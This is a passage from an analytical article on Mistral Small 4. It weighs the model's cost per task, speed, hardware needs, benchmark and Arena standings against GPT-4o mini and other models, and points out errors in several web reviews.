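| Output tokens for the whole index (millions) | 23.9 | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Cost per task | $0.04 | $0.35 | not given |
| Time per task | 1.7 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 4.6 minutes |

A thousand such tasks would cost about $40 with Small 4 and $350 with gpt-oss-120b. The gap is surprisingly wide, given that the two models have the same list prices and gpt-oss-120b writes only three times as much. The price of repeated input probably explains part of it. Providers often give a discount on text they have already processed in an earlier request, known as cached input. Artificial Analysis gives Small 4 a blended price of $0.10 per million tokens, assuming 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. If c is the price of cached input, then

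0.7c + 0.2 × $0.15 + 0.1 × $0.60 = $0.10,

so c is between one and two cents. The blended price of $0.16 that Artificial Analysis gives for gpt-oss-120b implies about ten cents.

Both models fail nearly all of these tasks, so the table mostly compares the cost of failed attempts. Cost relative to the work completed matters more to a buyer, and that depends on the tests. On version 4.1, Small 4 scored 20 at $0.10 per task, while Grok 4.3, a closed model from SpaceXAI, scored 38 at $0.15, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4*. Grok 4.3 therefore cost 50% more and scored nearly twice as high. On version 4.3, Small 4 scored 11 at $0.02 per task. OpenAI's cheap closed model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38 at $0.18, about three and a half times the score for nine times the cost.

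Small 4 isn't the cheapest open model either. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion parameters, cost $0.02 per task on version 4.1 and scored 15, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 122B A10B vs NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B*. It cost a fifth as much as Small 4 did at the time and scored three quarters as high. But within Mistral's own range, Small 4 is cheap for work it can do. Mistral Medium 3.5 costs $1.04 per task, 26 times as much as Small 4, and scores 5 on version 5.0, according to Artificial Analysis.

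### Output speed and the wait for an answer

Small 4 finishes tasks quickly mainly because it writes less. In April, Mistral's service produced 142 tokens per second in reasoning mode, according to Dataconomy. By the autumn the speed had risen to 179, well above the median of 106 for open models of similar size. But gpt-oss-120b reached 195 on the same version of the index, and Artificial Analysis lists 187 for Nemotron 3 Super. Qwen3.5 122B is slower, at 144 even without reasoning.

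The rivals' speeds are medians across several providers, so customers can often find one faster than the median. Artificial Analysis measured up to 484 tokens per second for Nemotron 3 Super at its launch. It lists 15 providers for gpt-oss-120b but only one for Small 4, Mistral itself, so Small 4 customers have fewer options if they want a faster service or a backup supplier.

In reasoning mode, the first token of the answer arrives after 14.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds without reasoning. The model spends the extra 13 seconds reasoning before it answers. That is enough time for about 2,200 tokens at 172 tokens per second, its November speed in Artificial Analysis' comparison with Qwen3.5 397B. The wait varies from week to week, and two other autumn readings were 12.8 and 15.6 seconds.

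Small 4 is terse, yet its wait for the first answer token is longer than that of gpt-oss-120b (10.2 seconds) or Nemotron 3 Super (8.6 seconds). This may be due to how Artificial Analysis calculates the wait. In version 4.3 of its index, it listed gpt-oss-120b at 0.77 seconds to the first token of any kind, 195 tokens per second and 11.03 seconds to the first answer token. These figures fit exactly 2,000 tokens of reasoning (0.77 + 2,000/195 = 11.03), which looks more like a standard allowance than a measured length. If Artificial Analysis still uses such an allowance, the published wait doesn't reflect Small 4's brief reasoning, and the real wait on easy questions could be much shorter.

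The delay matters in a live chat but hardly at all in overnight document processing. A chat service could keep reasoning off by default and turn it on for hard questions, accepting lower scores on the rest.

Nobody appears to have checked Mistral's two claims about how Small 4's speed compares with Mistral Small 3's. The setup guide for SGLang, a program for running models, repeats both claims but has only "TODO" where its own speed results should be.

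### Hardware for running it yourself

At eight bits per parameter, Small 4's weights fill about 119 GB. The chips also need room for a cache of intermediate results for every token in every open conversation, so the practical requirement is higher. Published recommendations differ:

| Source | Minimum at 8 bits |
|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Four H100, two H200 or one DGX B200 |
| vLLM | Two H200, two B200 or two AMD MI300X |
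| SGLang | Two H100, two H200 or one B200 |

Two H100s have 160 GB of memory, which leaves about 40 GB after the weights are loaded. That may be enough for a few users with short texts. The four H100s Mistral lists leave 200 GB. Even two H200s, with 282 GB, can run out of memory at the full context length, in which case vLLM suggests halving the context limit or using the 4-bit version. Mistral's third option is a DGX B200, which is a complete server with eight chips, but Mistral probably means a single B200.

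The 4-bit version takes up 60 to 70 GB and fits on one chip. Mistral made it with the vLLM and Red Hat teams by compressing the finished model, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B NVFP4*. It uses NVFP4, a number format that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips handle directly. Mistral AI recommends the 8-bit version for the best accuracy, but doesn't say how much worse the 4-bit one is on long inputs. The independent scores don't measure this difference either, because Artificial Analysis tested Small 4 through Mistral's own service. A buyer who wants the 4-bit version for long contracts or reports should test it on those documents first.

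OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights at about four bits, so it fits on a single H100 as released, as Artificial Analysis (2025) noted. Its published scores apply to that version, so users do not have to give up accuracy to save memory. Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the smaller models that outscored Small 4, also fit on one H100, but they use four to five times as many parameters per token as Small 4 does, so each token takes more computation.

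The increase in memory is greatest for users of Mistral's earlier small models. A 4-bit version of Mistral Small 3.2 runs on one 24 GB graphics card with a short context, according to Hugging Face's *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506*. Small 4 needs nearly three times as much memory for its 4-bit weights alone.

### Measured speeds on a desktop machine

The most detailed independent measurements come from NVIDIA's user forum. In *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang* (2026), a user named William ran the 4-bit version on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. William used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Each check produced about two tokens on average, instead of one. William later turned on a faster scheduling option, and another user posted results for vLLM without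 a draft model.

| Set-up | One user | Four users | Sixteen users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, first attempt | 23 | 46 | 79 |
| SGLang, faster scheduling | 28 | 49 | 93 |
| vLLM, no draft model | 29 | 74 | not tested |

The figures are tokens per second for all users together. One person gets readable speed, but sixteen people would get only 5 or 6 tokens per second each, and the first SGLang set-up crashed at 32 users. Reasoning is slow, as the 2,200 tokens that take 13 seconds on Mistral's service would take about 80 seconds here.

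William wanted Small 4 to match the speed of gpt-oss-120b. He put that model at 50 to 60 tokens per second, about twice Small 4's speed, but posted no test of it. The prompts were short random text, so the results are weak evidence of performance on long documents. SGLang also warned that a mismatch in number formats could reduce accuracy on this hardware.

William limited the context to 65,536 tokens, citing a lack of memory, but judging by the log, there seems to have been room for more. The machine set aside 19.55 GB for a cache of 910,897 tokens, so a full-length text of 262,144 tokens would have taken less than 6 GB.

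Small 4 isn't in Artificial Analysis's server comparison, which came out five days before the model did. The test ran several open models on eight B200 chips with inputs of 50,000 tokens. Nemotron 3 Super processed 11% more per chip than gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3.5 122B processed 40% less than Nemotron.

Renting hardware to run Small 4 costs less than paying Mistral only with heavy use. The cloud company Vultr rents B200 chips from $3.50 an hour each, which would buy 5.8 million output tokens from Mistral. To match Mistral's output price, one chip would have to generate about 1,600 tokens per second continuously. The threshold is lower for work with long inputs, since Mistral charges for those too. Most smaller organisations would fall well short, so their reason to run Small 4 themselves would be control over their data.

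## Does it beat GPT-4o mini, and what did French reviewers find?

Mistral Small 4 beats GPT-4o mini on the independent measures available for both models, even with reasoning switched off. But GPT-4o mini is easy to beat in 2026. It is 20 months older than Small 4, and Mistral's previous small model had already overtaken it. Most of the newer cheap models from OpenAI and Google score well above Small 4. French reviewers add little evidence, because the apparently French article that compared the two models reports no tests of its own.

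### Why compare it with GPT-4o mini?

GPT-4o mini is a closed model that OpenAI released in July 2024 as a cheaper version of GPT-4o. It reads text and images, has no reasoning mode and can take in 128,000 tokens, half as many as Small 4. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size. It launched at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, the same prices Mistral charges for Small 4, so customers who pay by the token have a reason to compare the two.

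Mistral had compared its earlier models with GPT-4o mini. VORLUX AI's *Mistral Small 24B* reproduces a table from the model card for Mistral Small 3, the chat model released in January 2025, in which Small 3 scores 66.3% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-4o mini scores 61.7%. VORLUX AI contrasts these "real benchmarks" with marketing, but Mistral wrote the model card. In March 2025, Yadav's *Small Model Benchmark Battle* covered the release of Mistral Small 3.1 as a contest with GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3.

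By March 2026, Mistral had stopped comparing its small models with GPT-4o mini. The text of its release post for Small 4 names gpt-oss-120b and Qwen models as the outside rivals. Reviewers who still used GPT-4o mini were probably repeating the comparison from earlier launches.

### Emelia's comparison

Emelia sells software for finding and emailing potential customers. It appears to be French, since it charges in euros and its English-language article has a screenshot with a French caption. However, there is no mention of its home country in the article. A co-founder who signs as Niels published the article on 17 March 2026, the day after Small 4 came out.

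The article compares Small 4 and GPT-4o mini on two tests but gives no source, reasoning mode or settings. Each score can be at least partly traced.

| Model and test | Score in Emelia's table | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| Small 4, GPQA Diamond | 71.2% | Mistral's release charts, probably without reasoning |
| GPT-4o mini, GPQA Diamond | 40.2% | OpenAI's own launch figures from 2024 |
| Small 4, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | Mistral's release charts, probably without reasoning |
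| GPT-4o mini, MMLU-Pro | 64.8% | Unknown; Mistral's 2025 model card has 61.7% |

The table therefore mixes scores from different testers. On MMLU-Pro, this didn't inflate Small 4's lead, which is 13.2 points in Emelia's table but would be 16.3 with the GPT-4o mini score from Mistral's older model card.

The 31-point lead over GPT-4o mini that Emelia gives Small 4 on GPQA Diamond is probably too large for Small 4 without reasoning. Artificial Analysis measured 57.1% in that mode, which cuts the lead to 17 points. The gap is still substantial, at about 43% to 20% after correcting for guessing. With reasoning on, Small 4 scored 76.9%, which widens its lead to 37 points. Emelia suggests that a company chatbot could handle 90% of questions without reasoning, and the 17-point lead is the relevant one for those.

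One company tested both models for the Intelligence Index. MEO Advisors lists GPT-4o mini at 12.6 on version 4.0. Small 4 scored 18.6 without reasoning and 26.9 with it. Emelia is therefore right that Small 4 is better, but its table is weak evidence for how much better.

Comparison with the older GPT-4o mini also overstates how much of an advance Small 4 was. Mistral Small 3.2, which scored 15.1, had already beaten GPT-4o mini with a fifth of Small 4's parameters.

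Emelia's article is less reliable on other rivals. It says Qwen3.5 122B has about 22 billion active parameters, but the "A10B" in the model's full name stands for 10 billion. The wrong number may come from an older model, Qwen3 235B A22B. The article's main argument is that Small 4 offers the quality of a large model for little computation, and the error exaggerates that advantage over Qwen. With 22 billion active parameters, Qwen would need more than three times as much computation per token as Small 4, but the true ratio is about 1.5.

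The heading above the scores also names Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3, but the table has columns only for GPT-4o mini and Microsoft's Phi-4, and both of Phi-4's entries are "N/A". The table therefore doesn't help readers choose between Small 4 and another open model.

No French news outlet is known to have published a hands-on test of Small 4 with its prompts and results. One may exist, but for now French reviews provide no independent evidence about the quality of the model's French.

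### Newer cheap closed models

OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o mini several times, and Google sells cheap models called Flash and Flash-Lite. The table compares the models on version 4.0 of the index. The scores for the closed models come from MEO Advisors' list.

| Model | Index, version 4.0 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.5 |
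| **Mistral Small 4, reasoning** | **26.9** |
| GPT-5 nano | 26.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (September 2025) | 19.4 |
| **Mistral Small 4, non-reasoning** | **18.6** |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6 |

With reasoning, Small 4 is level with GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. It trails GPT-5.4 nano by 17 points, which is more than its lead over GPT-4o mini. Without reasoning, it scores the same as the August 2024 version of the full-size GPT-4o.

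MEO Advisors gives one score per model and doesn't say which reasoning setting each score is for. Some of the closed models may therefore score higher in another mode, and a model may score lower if a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

The list includes no version of Claude Haiku, so it doesn't show how Haiku compares with Small 4. *Claude Haiku 4.5 vs Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives prices of $1 per million input tokens for Haiku and $0.15 for Small 4, both checked on 9 November, so Haiku costs nearly seven times as much for input. The page already classes Haiku 4.5 as a legacy model.

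By autumn, Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Flash led Small 4 by a much wider margin. Artificial Analysis gives Flash 41 at its high setting, compared with 11 for Small 4, on a later and harder version of the index. Artificial Analysis also publishes scores for particular kinds of work.

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | Mistral Small 4, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 41 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | 47 | 10 |
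| Strategy and operations | 48 | 7 |
| Law | 52 | 13 |
| Cost per task | $1.24 | $0.02 |

Gemini cost about 60 times as much per task for less than four times the score.

### What blind voters prefer

Arena, formerly LMSYS Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. Visitors enter a prompt, read two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and choose the one they prefer. The site turns these choices into Elo-like ratings. On 22 November, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes.

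In June 2026, Small 4 had an overall Arena rating of 1,357 from 17,712 votes, enough that the standard error should be only about 3 points. Its coding rating was 1,413, but Arena calculates coding ratings separately, so the higher number doesn't mean Small 4 is better at coding than at ordinary chat.

GPT-4o mini ranked 277th in November. Its rating has to be estimated from that rank, because Arena's overview shows ratings only for the leading models and those that offer the best score for their cost. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B has a rating of 1,305 but no stated rank. Arena names the model at every rank below 210th except 294th, and Granite 4.1 8B very probably holds that place, since its successor, Granite 4.2 8B, ranks only 304th. GPT-4o mini is 17 places above 294th, so its rating should be at least 1,305.

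On these figures, Small 4 leads GPT-4o mini by at most 52 points. Under the Elo formula, that gives it an expected share of wins of at most 57%. The ratings are five months apart and may have drifted a little, but the lead is still small. Someone trying both models on a few everyday prompts might well not notice which was better.

Earlier Mistral models did worse with voters than you would expect from their benchmark scores. Small 3 ranks 319th and Small 3.1 ranks 297th, both below GPT-4o mini, although Small 3 beat it on MMLU-Pro in Mistral's own table. Small 3.2, at 221st, was the first of these models to rank above GPT-4o mini.

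If Small 4 is still on the board, the same gaps in the list mean it ranks 210th or higher. That would place it above gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, which beat it on the Intelligence Index. Other models' relative positions also often differ between Arena and that index.

| Model | Arena rank, November 2026 | Index, version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 211 | 10 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 218 | 36 |
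| Mistral Small 3.2 | 221 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 227 | 33 |
| GPT-5 nano | 247 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 277 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 278 | 24 |

Gemma 3 27B has the lowest index score in this table but the best Arena rank. GPT-4o mini and gpt-oss-20b rank next to each other on Arena, although gpt-oss-20b scored almost twice as high on the index. The two rankings measure different things. Artificial Analysis gives models hard questions and long tasks that they can fail outright, while most Arena visitors ask for things that every modern model can do, so tone, layout and clarity can decide the vote. Those qualities matter in a general chat assistant, but the index is a better guide for a program that has to change customer records correctly.

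### French voters on compar:IA

The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, which the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate set up to collect conversations and votes in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues describe how it works in *compar:IA* (2026). A visitor writes a prompt and sees two unlabelled answers side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, react to single messages or vote for one of the models. The site reveals the models' names only after that, along with an estimate of the electricity they used.

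The site opened in October 2024 and had gathered more than 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. About 89% of its prompts are in French. Its ranking, launched in November 2025, combines votes with reactions to individual messages. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, which links rating gaps to expected wins in the same way as the Elo formula.

Termignon and colleagues' ranking dates from five weeks before Small 4's release, so it can't show how the model compares with GPT-4o mini. The site updates its ranking every week and may have added Small 4 since. A result there would be useful because it would come from people judging the model's French on questions they chose themselves.

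However, the site's voters don't represent French users as a whole. Schools and universities use it heavily, and science and education account for almost a third of the topics. The national digital-skills platform PIX has added the site to an AI course that more than 1.5 million students were expected to take in 2026, so students may come to dominate the votes. Termignon and colleagues call the rankings indicative and warn that the results depend on who takes part and what those people ask.

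aivancity, a French school for AI, goes further and argues that the votes measure taste. In its view, voters reward fluent, friendly answers and usually don't check the facts, and models trained on a lot of French have an advantage. The school has an interest here, as the same article recommends its own benchmark-based rankings as more reliable. But its account of the 2025 results does allow a test of the argument against Arena, where most of the activity is in English.

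| Model | compar:IA, 2025 | Arena, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1st | 164th |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2nd | 161st |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3rd | 217th |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7th | 227th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | outside the top ten | 81st |

Arena's list is longer and includes many newer models, so only the order of these five can be compared. Four of them rank in nearly the same order on both sites, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far ahead of the other four on Arena and behind them all on compar:IA.

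That partly fits the criticism. French voters clearly wanted something different from Arena's voters, whether in language, style or subject. But a home advantage for French models can't be the whole explanation, because two Google models came second and third, and Arena's voters also rank Mistral Medium 3.1 above gpt-oss-120b. Natural French is also a strength in a model meant for French users. The more serious problem is that voters may prefer a confident wrong answer, and Small 4 gives many wrong answers on specialist facts.

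### Three hands-on tasks

Mishra tried Small 4 on three everyday jobs in Mistral's online playground and published the prompts. The guide doesn't give the reasoning setting.

The first prompt describes a software company with three subscription plans and asks for each plan's monthly revenue, the plan most at risk and one change of strategy. Basic has 12,000 users at $5, Standard has 7,500 at $12 and Premium has 2,000 at $25, so their revenues are $60,000, $90,000 and $50,000. They lose 18%, 9% and 3% of their customers respectively. Mishra reports that Small 4 calculated the revenues correctly and picked Basic as the plan most at risk. That choice is also correct by lost revenue, since Basic loses $10,800 per period, compared with $8,100 for Standard and $1,500 for Premium.

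For the coding task, Small 4 had to fix a short Python function that should compute an average but adds up the positions of the numbers in the list rather than the numbers themselves. Given 10, 20 and 30, it adds 0, 1 and 2 and returns 1 instead of 20. Replacing the loop with Python's built-in `sum` fixes the bug and makes the code faster. A careful answer would also mention that the function crashes on an empty list. The guide shows Small 4's answer as an image but doesn't assess it.

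The last task was to rewrite a blunt 34-word email about a missing dataset politely in under 120 words. Mishra calls the result perfect and praises the model for adding a placeholder for a deadline. The original email had no deadline, so another reader might find the placeholder unwanted.

These tasks show that Small 4 can handle simple office requests, but they can't show that it is better than GPT-4o mini. Mishra gave the prompts only to Small 4, reports one answer to each, and knew which model had written it. A model that succeeded at only half of such tasks would pass both assessed tasks a quarter of the time. GPT-4o mini would probably also do well on prompts this easy. A blind comparison of both models' answers to the same prompts would have been more informative.

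### Errors in web reviews

Some pages about Small 4 contain mistakes large enough to reverse a buyer's conclusion. The clearest case is LLMBase's *Mistral Small 4*, which describes the new model correctly but dates its release to 17 September 2024, eighteen months too early. Its scores also seem to come from an older Mistral model. They include 38.1% on GPQA Diamond, 19 points below what Artificial Analysis measured for Small 4 without reasoning, and 10.2 on the Intelligence Index. GPT-4o mini scored 40.2% and 12.6 on the same tests, so anyone relying on LLMBase's numbers would conclude that GPT-4o mini is the better model.

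*Mistral Small 4 Review 2026* (2026) rates the model 8.4 out of 10 without describing any test of its own. It puts the price at $0.40 per million input tokens, while Mistral AI charges $0.15. The review also mentions the $0.15 price but says $0.40 is the standard price with reasoning enabled. Mistral has no surcharge for reasoning. The $0.40 may be another model's price, since Emelia lists the same input price for Mistral Medium 3.1.

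The review's advice on self-hosting is wrong even at the prices it quotes. It recommends renting hardware once a company processes about 10 billion tokens a month, and puts the rent at $18,000 to $23,000. At the review's prices, Mistral would charge $4,000 to $6,000 for that volume, depending on the mix of input and output. At Mistral's real prices, $18,000 buys 30 billion output tokens or 120 billion input tokens, so renting saves money only at a volume at least three times the review's figure.

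It also gets the model's size, settings and ranking wrong. It treats 242 GB as the minimum memory for the weights, about twice what Mistral's standard 8-bit version needs. It tells developers to choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, but as Willison noted on release day, the options are "none" and "high". It calls Small 4 the strongest small open model on the Intelligence Index as of May 2026, but Qwen3.5 27B had already scored 42, compared with 27 for Small 4.

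Design for Online lists the correct prices for Small 4 but calls them "among the most expensive on the market". Its own ranking contradicts this: Small 4 is 240th of 561 models for input price and 261st for output price, near the middle whichever way the list is sorted. Small 4 is cheap among open models of similar size. Artificial Analysis gives their median prices as $0.30 for input and $0.90 for output, so Small 4 costs half the median for input and two thirds for output.
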